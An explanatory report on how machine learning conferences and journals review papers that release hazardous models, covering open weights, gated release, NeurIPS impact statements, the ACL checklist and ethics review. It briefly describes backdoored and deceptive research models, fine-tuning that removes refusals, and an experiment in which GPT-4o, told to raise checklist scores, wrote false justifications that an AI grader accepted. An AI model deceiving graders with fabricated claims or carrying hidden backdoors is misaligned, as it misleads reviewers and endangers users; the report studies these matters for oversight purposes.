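# How conferences and journals review papers that release dangerous AI models

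## Background: the paper, the model and the review

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds systems by fitting them to data instead of writing their rules by hand. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences. Large conferences, such as the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), work much as journals do in other fields. Authors submit a full paper, other researchers judge it without knowing who wrote it, and the organisers accept or reject it. Many papers come with a model, a trained system that other people can download and use, and some of those models could help a person commit fraud or design a poison. Reviewers mostly judge whether a result is correct and new. Since 2020, when NeurIPS began to ask authors about the effects of their work on society, conferences have also asked authors about harm, and some recruit separate reviewers for papers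 that raise ethical concerns.

### Weights, copies and fine-tuning

A model of this kind consists of a program that lays out a long sequence of arithmetic and a list of numbers, called weights, that the arithmetic uses. During training, a computer repeatedly runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Researchers then save the weights in a file called a checkpoint. Anyone who has that file can run the model, copy it or train it further.

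Developers choose how much of this to share. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment that over 30 countries and international bodies advised on, arranges the options on a scale. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next come models that people use through an application or a programming interface, while the weights stay on the developer's own computers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a fully open release adds the training code and data. Academic norms favour openness. The NeurIPS code of ethics (2026) asks authors who release research artefacts to make accessible whatever outsiders need to examine them, including weights.

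A developer who keeps a model's weights private can monitor its use, cut off abusers, repair safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. That copy runs on its holder's machine without the developer's involvement. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but a determined user can still find a copy that somebody stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make holders of old copies install a corrected version. Someone who alters a model for harmful ends can pass the altered copy on, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, and the original developer has no way to trace later misuse back to its source.

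Gated release is a middle option between offering a public download and keeping the model on a locked server. The authors share the weights or data only with people who apply, identify themselves or accept terms. On Hugging Face, the main public library of models, a gated model is one whose authors have turned on access requests. According to the site's page on gated datasets, users hand over contact details and accept the authors' conditions, and the owner can download a list of who asked. Gating gives the authors a record of requests and a chance to refuse them, but does little to control what an approved person does with the file afterwards.

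Most academic teams cannot afford to train a large model from scratch, so they start from a base model that a company or consortium has already trained on very broad data. Fine-tuning trains this model further, for a shorter time, on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It adjusts the model's weights and gives the team a modified model to keep or publish. Developers also use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that declines dangerous requests.

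*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and others that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities". It adds a thin layer, which Jain and others call a wrapper, and a little more fine-tuning can quickly bring a hidden ability back. An assistant that refuses to explain something may therefore still hold the knowledge. One response is to keep dangerous material out of the original training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to uncover. Bengio and colleagues report that this resists tampering far better than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

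### Hazardous models in academic papers

In this report, a hazardous model is one whose weights could help someone cause serious harm, or one that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. Researchers build several kinds for academic papers, usually for legitimate reasons.

To test how well a company's safeguards hold, researchers sometimes remove a model's safety training and measure what it then does. The result might be a chat model that will write a convincing fraud letter on request when the original refused.

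Other teams build misbehaviour to study it. They may train a model to deceive the people who question it, or give it a hidden trigger, called a backdoor. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code until a certain phrase appears in the request, and then write code with a security hole. Such experiments can also cause faults that the researchers did not intend. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a model trained to give insecure coding advice later produced unsafe instructions in unrelated areas.

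Biological and chemical design models generate designs for new molecules or proteins. A model that can design candidate drugs could also design poisons, and NeurIPS gives its authors a paper on AI drug discovery as the reading on dual use. Most of the top-performing biological tools with high potential for misuse are fully open source, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by the British institute BISI on the assessment of the same name.

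Other models generate fake faces and voices. A model that can read any text in a particular living person's voice could help a studio dub a film, but it could also help a scammer impersonate that person on a call to their parents. According to Bengio and colleagues, the misuse of AI-generated content for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented. A company that runs such a generator on its own servers can label all of the output, but someone with a local copy can leave the label out.

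Most of these models are dual use, meaning that people can use them for both good and harm. Official definitions are often narrower. The European Union's covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications, which fits a nerve agent better than a cloned voice. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who work on language technology and then defined dual use in that field as the malicious reuse of artefacts that were developed "without harmful intent". The definition excludes unintended harms, such as a translation system that reproduces gender bias, and tasks whose main purpose is already harmful. Because it depends on the makers' intent, it is a sensible way to judge researchers but little help in judging how dangerous a model is. A deceptive model that a safety laboratory trained for an experiment will deceive just as well when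 a stranger runs it.

### The life of a conference paper

The example below is NeurIPS 2026, and other large machine learning conferences follow a broadly similar order. The dates come from the NeurIPS calendar and the guidelines for its evaluations and datasets track, which shares the main track's timetable. The deadline for final versions is the one listed for datasets papers.

| Step | NeurIPS 2026 | Who could ask about the model |
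|---|---|---|
| Experiments | before May | co-authors, supervisor or employer, funder, university ethics board |
| Preprint | whenever the authors like | any reader, the site that hosts the paper |
| Submission | 4 May (abstract), 6 May (paper) | the authors themselves, as they fill in the form |
| Technical reviews | 29 May to 25 June | reviewers, area chair |
| Ethics flag and ethics review | 6 to 20 July, late cases to 13 August | ethics reviewers |
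| Author response | 22 July to 3 August | reviewers, ethics reviewers and area chair, in writing |
| Decision | 24 September | area chairs, program chairs |
| Final version | 6 November | program chairs |
| Public weights | whenever the authors like | the hosting site, anyone who downloads the file |

The people who see a research plan before work begins are best placed to stop a dangerous experiment, but they often have no reason to look for this kind of hazard. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compares who reviews research and when. A university's institutional review board approves studies before they begin, but its purpose is to protect participants, and it pays less attention to what others later do with the results. A team that fine-tunes a model on its own computers, with no human participants, may never need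 the board's approval. Some funders ask applicants about a project's wider effects, but mostly in words that encourage them to describe the benefits. Conferences ask about both harms and benefits, but they do so after the work is done and the model exists.

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, for example on the archive arXiv, before or without peer review. NeurIPS does not reject a submission because a preprint under the authors' names is already online, and it tells reviewers not to search for one. Authors don't need a referee's approval to post a preprint, and they can post the model's weights on the same day.

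Authors remove their names from the paper before submitting it and attach a checklist, a form with set questions on topics such as reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. They may add code and data. Reviewers, who are researchers in the same field, then score the paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality. An area chair oversees the reviews for a group of papers, and program chairs run the programme and make the final decisions.

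The review form has ethics boxes near the end. A reviewer with a major concern flags the paper by ticking a box such as "Safety and security" or "Deception and harassment". Area chairs can flag papers too. The flag is meant for doubtful cases. In the datasets track, NeurIPS tells reviewers to use it only when the work seems to raise an ethical issue and they do not feel able to judge how serious it is or to suggest a remedy. One example it gives is a dataset for testing child-safety guardrails that seems to lack proper gated access.

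Clear cases go straight to the area chair. One of the main handbook's examples is a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. The reviewer decides whether to ask for a revision or recommend rejection, so a paper whose dual-use problem looks obvious to a technical reviewer may never reach an ethics specialist.

The conference recruits ethics reviewers, separately from the technical reviewers, to assess the flagged papers. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) describes their work as a second round of review. They comment on risks and recommend ways for the authors to reduce them, but they cannot reject a paper.

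During the author response period, authors read the reviews, including any ethics comments, and reply in writing. They cannot upload a revised paper at this stage, so if a reviewer says a model needs gated access, they can only promise to add it. Late ethics reviews can arrive until 13 August, ten days after the authors' discussion with reviewers closes, although NeurIPS says authors will get a chance to answer any extra reviews that the program chairs request.

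Area chairs then draft decisions and agree on them with more senior colleagues, and the program chairs make the final decisions. In extreme cases the chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. Once a paper is accepted, its authors revise it in response to the reviews, put their names back on it and supply public links to their code and data. If they have withheld the model weights until now, this is the natural time to publish them. The conference timetable doesn't require them to wait, though, and a model whose paper appears in November may have been on a hosting site since May.

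### How a journal differs

At a journal, an editor handles the paper from start to finish. The editor sends it to referees, passes their objections to the authors, and can ask for further changes as often as needed. Journal papers don't share a decision date, so an editor who is uneasy about a model can hold the paper until the authors have dealt with the problem. A conference program chair, with thousands of papers and one notification date, has much less freedom to do this.

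A journal's open calendar also gives the editor time to consult outside advisers, such as a biosecurity specialist who would not normally be a referee. The life sciences have had more practice at this than computer science. In *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, Srikumar et al. (2022) trace the United States' National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which was created to prevent the misuse of biomedical research, to the anthrax attacks of 2001, and they see AI research at a similar point. Machine learning also has journals, and at least one of them, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, publishes ethics guidelines that cover consent for data and the use of datasets that their creators have withdrawn.

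A journal can also act after publication. Prunkl and colleagues give the example of an article in the journal PNAS on how emotions spread through social networks. After other researchers protested, the editors attached an expression of concern to the article but left it in print.

### Three questions about review

Many people, then, can ask about a model. Kaffee and colleagues found that the language researchers they surveyed thought about misuse mainly when choosing a project and writing it up, and less after submitting the paper, although harms are often easier to see once the model is finished. That leaves much of the work to reviewers and editors. Do any of them check how the authors store the weights and whom they share them with? An ethics reviewer normally sees a paper only after somebody has flagged it, so how often do reviewers flag hazardous models? Reviewers and editors decide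 about the paper, but the hazard comes from a model file that strangers may already have. How much influence can review have over the model itself?

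## NeurIPS impact statements and the checklist that replaced them

Authors decide how much to tell reviewers about the dangers of a model. Computing researchers usually wrote only about the benefits of their work, and in 2018 Brent Hecht and eleven co-authors proposed that peer reviewers should expect a discussion of the harms too. Their proposal, *It's Time to Do Something*, appeared on a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, thought the proposal was meant to show other researchers the likely effects of a piece of work and to get authors to think about harm and look for ways to reduce it.

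NeurIPS required every submission to its 2020 conference to include a statement of the work's broader impact, and asked for bad outcomes as well as good ones. The statement did not count towards the page limit. A very theoretical paper could state that the question did not apply.

It was unclear to authors what would happen if they wrote a poor statement. NeurIPS said in its FAQ that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned in the call for papers that it might reject one for ethical reasons. It also asked reviewers to check that authors had addressed impact adequately, but set no standard for adequacy. About 9% of submissions had no statement, and NeurIPS required accepted papers to include one before publication.

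### What authors wrote in 2020

Nanayakkara and colleagues put the 1,899 accepted papers in random order, read their impact statements, and sorted passages into themes. They stopped at 300 statements, when reading more added little new, and then counted how often the main themes occurred. Efficiency was the most common, appearing in 30% of statements, mostly as a technical gain. Bias and fairness appeared in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. Only 6% discussed effects on jobs.

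Some authors warned that malicious people might use their methods, and one team named fake news, impersonation and deceit. The study does not count these warnings. Its closest figure is that 18 of the 300 statements mentioned effects on the media, mainly the making or spreading of misinformation. Other authors argued that their work added no danger. A team that reconstructed human bodies from ambiguous images wrote that its method improved on existing ones and so was unlikely to help anyone misuse a technology already available.

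The study did not measure how often authors discussed releasing their models. It found 17 statements about making a technology available to more people, and their authors mostly saw wider access as a benefit. But a team working on image generation pointed out that making content easier to create also makes harmful deepfakes easier to create.

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) covered all 1,898 published statements. They extracted the text with software and read every statement of 60 words or fewer to judge whether it was a real attempt. They classed 185, or 10%, as opting out. About a quarter of papers in theory and optimisation opted out, compared with 2% in applications.

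The average statement had 169 words, roughly seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and its writers had help from colleagues who worked mainly on those questions, which few others had.

Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to see whether impact statements gave equal space to harms and benefits. Words akin to "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and words akin to "negative" 3.6 times. For "strength" and "limitation", the averages were 1.3 and 0.6. The measure is crude, as they acknowledge, because it misses benefits described in other words, such as a claim that a method could help hospitals. But Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read the statements, also found authors who left out negative impacts or mentioned them only in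 a closing caveat.

The word "malicious" occurs 113 times in the whole collection, about half as often as "medical", so it appears in at most about 6% of statements. The share that discusses misuse may well be higher, since authors can describe it in other words, but the study includes no direct count of statements that mention misuse or plans for releasing a model. Both studies also cover only accepted papers, so neither sample would include the statement from a paper that NeurIPS rejected over a dangerous model.

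### Arguments for and against the requirement

Before these analyses appeared, Prunkl and colleagues had set out what a compulsory statement might achieve and how it might fail. The argument for requiring one is that the people who built a method know where it breaks down and can often guess what others will use it for. If they write this down early, other researchers can work on defences, and lawmakers get more time to respond to a technology that usually moves faster than they do. Having to think about misuse may also lead researchers to choose their next project differently, and over the years a field could come to treat such thinking as a normal part of the job. Together, the statements would show where researchers agree and disagree about a risk.

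The objections to impact statements begin with the difficulty of predicting what research will lead to. A general technique can end up in many applications, and even social scientists who specialise in predicting the effects of technology find it hard. Computer scientists rarely have any training in it, so their statements might be little more than speculation, and readers might trust a paper too much because it lists a few mild risks. Authors rushing to meet a deadline will spend their time on the experiments, and those who work for companies have a reason to choose risks that do not embarrass their employer. Some might conclude that ethics is a formality to complete once the research is over.

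Several of the worries Prunkl and colleagues raised had a precedent. A British research funder once asked nanoscience applicants to list the risks of their projects, including risks to society. Very few applicants mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews afterwards, they said they had lacked guidance and felt out of their depth. The applicants who dealt with larger effects had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects.

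Nine authors in ten attempted an impact statement in 2020, including three-quarters of those in theory, who were explicitly allowed to skip it. Ashurst and colleagues took this as evidence that the rule prompted reflection, but they also found short, one-sided statements of the kind that Prunkl and colleagues had feared. They cite a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and nearly half had spent less than one. Some respondents who supported the rule said its most valuable part was the thinking it required, and 16% had asked someone outside the project for help.

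Neither study could test the supporters' strongest claim, that writing about harm changes what researchers do, because both examined only the text of the statements. NeurIPS announced the requirement in early 2020, when many of the projects were well advanced, and Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded from the wording that authors had probably written their statements near the end of the research.

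### The checklist

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, that year's program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained that authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more freedom over how to discuss it in their papers. The chairs replaced the section with a checklist and built it into the paper template so that authors would see the questions while they were still writing.

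Harm to society thus became one subject on a form that also covers topics such as reproducibility. In 2021 authors answered yes, no or "n/a" to the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The chairs accepted "no" as an answer and told reviewers to reward authors who were open about the dangers of their work. This leniency makes sense because authors who expect a penalty for admitting a risk will admit fewer risks. But it also limits what the answer can show, since a team that puts a dangerous model online and describes the danger accurately can truthfully answer "yes".

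The rules for 2026 keep most of this arrangement. They come from the current handbook of NeurIPS.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate section on impact | compulsory | optional | optional |
| What authors should discuss | benefits and harms | harms | harms |
| Page limit | statement did not count | discussion counts | discussion counts |
| Checklist on responsible research | none | compulsory at submission, optional in the published paper | compulsory at submission and in the published paper |

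The handbook tells authors that they don't need a section titled "broader impacts" but should still consider any negative effects, which they may discuss anywhere in the paper. In 2020 a paragraph about misuse didn't count toward the page limit. Since 2021 it has counted, which leaves less space for the experiments. The chairs added a ninth page to make room, but Ashurst and colleagues noted that authors could use that page for something else.

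The checklist has become more demanding for authors. By 2024 it had fifteen questions, including one about safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. Authors had to justify every answer, which had been optional in 2021. NeurIPS invites reviewers to use the checklist when they write their reviews but does not require it, and the handbook states that a "no" answer is typically not a reason to reject a paper.

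### What authors wrote once the section was optional

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues studied the checklist's first year in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*. Authors could now discuss harm anywhere, so the researchers used software to search the published papers and their supplements for phrases such as "societal impact" and "negative impact", and found a discussion in 768 papers, or 32.9%. The year before, every published paper had contained an impact statement, though one in ten had used it to opt out.

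The software could have missed papers that discussed harm in other words. To check, the team read a dozen of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no such discussion. But even if a fifth of those 1,566 papers had discussed harm, a sample of twelve would have included none of them about 7% of the time. The true share could therefore be somewhat above a third, but the fall from 2020 is too large for missed papers to explain.

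About a fifth of the papers that discussed societal impact did so only in the supplementary material, which NeurIPS does not require reviewers to read. A paper can therefore satisfy the checklist with a warning about misuse that no reviewer reads.

Liu and colleagues then closely read a random sample of 231 statements, of which 33 (14%) mentioned malicious users. Only a third of papers had a statement, so this suggests that about one published paper in twenty had one that mentioned deliberate misuse. A further category, found in 18% of statements, combined misuse with the limits of a model and warnings against using it for certain tasks, so misuse cannot be counted separately there. NeurIPS had asked for a discussion of negative effects that year, but 36% of the statements also discussed positive effects, and a few discussed only positive ones.

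Authors named much the same harms from paper to paper: deepfakes, fake news and surveillance that invades privacy. At least one team wrote that its work could help someone develop biochemical weapons. Liu and colleagues object to authors naming a harm that serious without explaining why the benefits outweigh it.

The researchers counted 26 statements (11%) that proposed a way to reduce a harm they described, and five (2.2%) whose authors had carried one out. One of the five raised concerns about the energy needed to train large models, and its authors offered a more efficient algorithm. Other authors left reducing the harms to the people who would apply the method, or to future research. Some argued that their paper's problems were common to the whole subfield and that it added no new ones.

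The argument that a release adds no new risk can be right, because one more model may make little difference if people can already download an equally capable one. But it depends on a comparison with what is already available, and authors who simply assert that the risk is not new have not made that comparison.

Liu and colleagues observed that authors who wrote about malicious users tended to treat the outcome as beyond their control. Authors who have not yet published their weights do have some control, and Liu and colleagues suggest limiting access to code or data as a possible response. They did not count how often authors discussed whether to publish their models.

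### A language model as checklist assistant

A conference with thousands of submissions has few people to check whether authors have filled in the checklist carefully. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah et al., 2024) tested whether a language model could help. Authors who planned to submit to NeurIPS could upload a draft with its completed checklist. For each of the fifteen questions, the tool gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the author's answer and justification, the conference's guidelines for that question and the text of the paper. GPT-4 returned comments and a score, and the tool showed the score to the author as either "no significant concerns" or "needs improvement". Reviewers did not see the results.

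Authors made 234 submissions, covering 184 different papers. All received "needs improvement" on at least eight questions, and more than half did on twelve or more, so a conference could not use the scores to identify careless authors.

Of the 63 authors who answered surveys both before and after using the tool, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something. They were volunteers, and most people who tried the tool did not return the second survey, but those who returned it and those who did not had started with similar expectations. Among 52 responses that described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness. In one case GPT-4 wrongly treated the word "interpretability" as a sign that the study involved human subjects.

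Goldberg and colleagues ran the tool several times on the same papers and compared how much its scores varied between runs and between papers. On fourteen questions, the scores varied less between runs than between papers, as they should. On the question of whether the research conforms to the NeurIPS code of ethics, they varied about as much between runs as between papers, so researchers releasing a hazardous model can learn very little from that score. Many authors had also marked the questions on societal impact and safeguards as not applicable, which may be correct for a mathematical proof but would be harder to defend for a voice-cloning system.

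Authors submitted 40 papers to the tool for a second check, and in 39 of them they had rewritten at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length. Authors had changed an answer in 22 papers, including three where they first marked the societal impact question as not applicable and later said they discussed it. In the survey, 14 authors planned to explain their checklist answers better and six planned to add detail about experiments, data or computing resources. Goldberg and colleagues do not attribute these changes to the tool, since authors revise drafts before a deadline anyway.

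The researchers also tested how easily someone could fool the assistant. They gave GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, the original checklists and told it to rewrite the justifications to get a higher score, without changing the papers. It had three attempts and could read the assistant's feedback after each. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were false, including one that described computing hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and one that gave a made-up web address for code. The assistant gave both full marks.

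Goldberg and colleagues built the assistant to help authors, who gain nothing by deceiving it. If a conference used it to enforce the rules, authors would have a reason to deceive it. A newer model would probably misread fewer papers, but that would not solve this problem, because the assistant checked authors' claims only against their own text and did not follow links. If authors wrote that their weights were available only on request, the assistant could not have detected a public download page.

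## The ACL responsible NLP checklist and the scope of ACL ethics review

Much of the research on language models appears at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a scholarly society for natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The largest include its annual meeting, EMNLP and NAACL, which share a reviewing service called ACL Rolling Review. Authors submit a paper to the service, receive reviews, and then commit the paper to one of the conferences. They also submit a form called the responsible NLP checklist with the paper, which borrows heavily from the 2021 NeurIPS checklist.

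### How the form works

In December 2021, ACL Rolling Review made a single checklist compulsory, replacing separate ethics and reproducibility checklists that it had only encouraged authors to use. The NAACL 2022 program chairs explained in *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* that chairs of earlier conferences had wanted reviewers to flag ethical problems more consistently, more clearly and earlier in the process.

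The form has 23 questions in five groups, each with a parent question followed by sub-questions. One parent question is "Did you use or create scientific artifacts?", where artifacts include code, data and models. Authors answer yes, no or N/A. The *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*, ACL Rolling Review's guidance for authors, asks those who answer "yes" to point to the relevant section of the paper, and those who answer "no" to give a reason or supply the missing information.

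*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) adds two rules that shorten the form for some authors. Authors need not justify an answer of N/A, and those who answer "no" to a parent question need not justify anything beneath it. A team that says it did not use or create artifacts can therefore skip the questions about licences, intended use and documentation.

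ACL Rolling Review tells authors that a properly justified "no" on the checklist is not grounds for rejection. It warns that it may desk-reject (turn down without a full review) submissions that systematically omit both section pointers and reasons. Reviewers use the answers as one factor in their evaluation.

ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) warns that incorrect or misleading checklist answers can also lead to desk rejection. Under the same notice, conferences from EMNLP 2025 onwards publish the completed checklist with each accepted paper. ACL Rolling Review hoped authors would think harder about their answers if other researchers could read them.

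To catch a misleading answer, a reviewer would have to compare it with the paper. Jinnath and Zhao doubt that many do, because checking a single answer can mean reading several sections. The worst form they found had more than 40 section references, which led to fewer than five different sections.

### The questions that touch a released model

Four sub-questions in the checklist are relevant to released models. One of them, A2, applies to every submission: "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" ACL Rolling Review gives disinformation, fake profiles and adversarial attacks as examples of risks. It asks authors to consider harms that could arise when a system works as intended, gives wrong results or is misused. It lists gated release among the ways to reduce risk, but it only suggests that authors consider citing earlier work on such measures, and does not ask whether they have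 gated their own model.

Question B2 asks whether authors discussed "the license or terms for use and/or distribution" of their artifacts. Authors who release something should include a licence and terms of use with it. A licence places legal conditions on people who have the file, but it does not control who can get it, and someone planning fraud is unlikely to read the licence.

Question B3 is mainly about data. Authors should not develop a commercial product from a dataset they received for research. They also report whether they specify an intended use for new artifacts. The guidance on B3 is the closest the form comes to asking about control of a model. Papers should describe efforts to limit use to circumstances in which the data or models "could be used safely". The guidance gives an accompanying data or model statement as an example, but such a statement does not prevent other uses.

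Question B5 asks for documentation of details such as the languages and demographic groups that an artifact covers. ACL Rolling Review recommends model cards, the pages that describe models on Hugging Face.

Under the guidance for question B4, authors who use personal data are expected to state in the paper what standards they applied to storing and processing it. The form has no equivalent question about model weights.

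Suppose a team fine-tunes a chat model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, then posts the weights publicly. The team could truthfully answer all four questions as follows.

| Question | Truthful answer | What the reader finds in that section |
|---|---|---|
| A2, risks | Yes, Section 8 | a sentence noting that people can misuse any language model |
| B2, licence and terms | Yes, Appendix B | the name of a licence that lets anyone reuse the model if they credit the authors |
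| B3, intended use | Yes, Section 3 | a statement that the model is for research |
| B5, documentation | Yes, Appendix C | the language of the training data and the number of examples |

None of these answers is misleading, so they are not grounds for desk rejection. A careful reviewer could complain that Section 8 is thin, but would not learn from the form that anyone can download the model.

Real answers can be just as brief. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) completed the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for a paper on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model reads. Their attacks rely on backdoors. For A2, they wrote that their section on ethical considerations discusses the risks. For B2, B3 and B5, they pointed to the parts of the paper that describe their benchmark, a set of test cases. They followed the instructions, and their paper may cover the risks thoroughly,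 but readers have to look beyond these answers to learn whether they released a model with a backdoor.

The 2026 ACL conference published a shorter form, with a printed note explaining that it used a subset of the full checklist. Of the four questions about a released model, the form keeps A2 and omits B2, B3 and B5. It is unclear from the note whether authors still answered the omitted questions when they submitted.

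Two of these shorter forms belong to papers on making models misbehave. The *Responsible NLP Checklist* of Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) accompanies a framework for backdoor attacks on AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks). They marked A2 as N/A, explaining that the work is a framework for assessing safety. They may have meant that the whole paper is about risk, but an N/A is hard to reconcile with guidance that lists adversarial attacks among the risks to discuss.

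Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) completed the *Responsible NLP Checklist* for a paper on fine-tuning methods that make models misaligned, meaning the models behave in ways their developers did not want. For A2 they gave only the name of a section. Their only explicit remark in the checklist about misuse of the methods is under B4, where they explain why they took no steps to protect personal data.

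### What authors answered at EMNLP 2025

Jinnath and Zhao collected the forms of all 3,214 papers in EMNLP 2025's main track and in Findings, a companion track for papers with a narrower contribution or a less exhaustive evaluation. Each form has 23 questions, for a total of 73,922 answers. They extracted the data from the published PDFs using software, including one of OpenAI's language models. They checked 71 of the forms against the originals by hand and found three errors in 2,911 items, so misread boxes are unlikely to have affected the results much.

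Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. They count both "no" and N/A answers to A2 as dismissals, because A2 is mandatory and they think no paper should be exempt from it. On the 1,809 main-track forms, A2 received 223 "no" answers, or about 12%, so most of the 53% must be N/A answers, at about 41% of papers.

That judgement seems too harsh for some papers. ACL Rolling Review expects many submissions to be foundational research without a particular application, and a study of how models represent grammar may have no risk worth discussing. But N/A is also the easiest choice for authors who would rather not discuss a dangerous model, because it requires no explanation. The percentage does not show how many N/A answers come from each group.

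The remaining 47% or so answered "yes". By comparison, a software search found a discussion of societal impact in about a third of NeurIPS 2021 papers. The EMNLP figure is self-reported, so it may be too high. Jinnath and Zhao found authors who answered "yes" to A2 by citing a limitations section that covered only technical weaknesses. The two did not have time to measure how often a cited section answers the question, which would be the most useful thing to know about the papers with hazardous models.

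They did measure the explanations that accompanied "no" answers, by counting words. More than ten words counted as adequate, one to ten as brief, and none as empty. Of 2,074 "no" answers in the main track that called for an explanation, 44.9% had a brief or empty one, mostly brief. A2 had the highest rate of blanks, at 17.1%. Authors who had not reported their use of AI assistants left only 3.1% of explanations blank.

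17.1% of 223 answers is about 38 papers. Jinnath and Zhao say the authors claim that their work carries no risks, but a "no" to A2 means only that the paper does not discuss risks, possibly because the authors forgot to.

A word count is also a poor measure of quality. A seven-word justification such as "Theoretical result; no system or data released" may be all a reviewer needs, while a dozen words of padding would pass. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge this and suggest that checklist researchers read the justifications in future work. The NAACL 2022 chairs had told authors that they expected only pointers to sections, not long justifications.

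On 281 main-track forms (15.5%), authors contradicted themselves by answering "no" to a parent question and "yes" to a question beneath it. The group of questions on artifacts had the most contradictions, with 171 forms. A reviewer who sees "no" at the top of that group has little reason to read on and could miss a model listed below. Jinnath and Zhao's abstract gives a contradiction rate of 6% of all checklists, which must be a different count, but they do not define it.

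All these figures describe accepted papers. The forms for rejected papers and for the industry, workshop and demonstration tracks are not public, and those for rejected papers may have been filled in less carefully. Jinnath and Zhao cite an analysis by Magnusson and others of 10,405 submissions to ACL conferences under a previous checklist. It found that papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often, and that some authors gave the same answer to every item. The correlation may only mean that careful researchers also write better papers, but it gives authors a reason to prefer "yes" even though a "no" officially carries no penalty.

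Authors often revise a paper between submission and publication, so its form may no longer match the published text. Jinnath and Zhao also believe that the authors knew their answers would become public, but the announcement came on 11 June 2025 and addressed people who were planning to commit papers to EMNLP, so some may already have completed the form.

Publishing the checklists has not put an end to blank answers either. The *Responsible NLP Checklist* of Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues, attached to a survey of NLP for social good, has an answer about limitations but none to any later question, including A2. A survey may have little to report about artifacts or experiments, and the answers could have been lost in a technical step, but the conference still published the form with the blanks.

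### Reporting before and after the checklist

The EMNLP figures come from a single conference, so they cannot show whether the form changes how authors behave. Evidence on that question comes from another part of the checklist, Group D, which covers human annotators, the people researchers recruit to label data or judge a system's output. Authors should report, among other things, what instructions they gave annotators and how they recruited and paid them.

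Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined how fully authors reported such details between 2018 and 2025. They searched the main ACL venues for papers likely to involve annotation and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details from 1,603 of them, which contained 2,667 separate annotation tasks. They scored each task by the share of applicable details that the paper reported. On 41 papers that people had labelled, the model matched the consensus labels about as closely as two people matched each other.

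They then ran an interrupted time series analysis, which fits a trend to the years before an event, extends it, and compares the extension with what happened afterwards. The event here was the introduction of the checklist in 2022. Scores had risen steadily from 2018 to 2021. They rose modestly in 2022 and kept improving after that, but more slowly than the earlier trend. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

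They offer two explanations. The average may hide opposite trends in different kinds of study, or the checklist may have put into writing what researchers had already begun doing, partly because NeurIPS had introduced its own form a year earlier. They also found that many more authors used annotators to judge model output after 2022, and that such papers report less. But scores levelled off at about the same time for papers that build datasets, so the changing mix of papers alone cannot explain the slowdown.

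The study does not show that the form had no effect. Four years is a short period for projecting a trend, and scores might have stalled without the checklist. Still, annotation is a favourable case for a checklist because the questions are concrete, authors know the answers, and they have little to lose by answering honestly. If the form made no clear difference there, it probably did less for A2, which requires judgement and may require authors to admit that their model is dangerous.

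### What an ethics reviewer may object to

Reviewers can still refer a paper with poor checklist answers for ethics review if their concern is within the scope of that review. At ACL Rolling Review, a reviewer or action editor (the equivalent of an area chair) flags the paper and gives a reason. Ethics chairs make an initial assessment and assign some of the flagged papers for a full ethics review.

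Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) wrote *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* to reduce the number of ethics flags. After several reviewing cycles, they found that a huge majority of these flags came without a proper reason. Reviewers had left the field empty or entered something like "No ethical concerns". Many others had flagged papers because the ethics section was missing or the checklist was incomplete. Alikhani and Prabhakaran argue that such flags waste the time of ethics chairs and reviewers and may delay valuable research.

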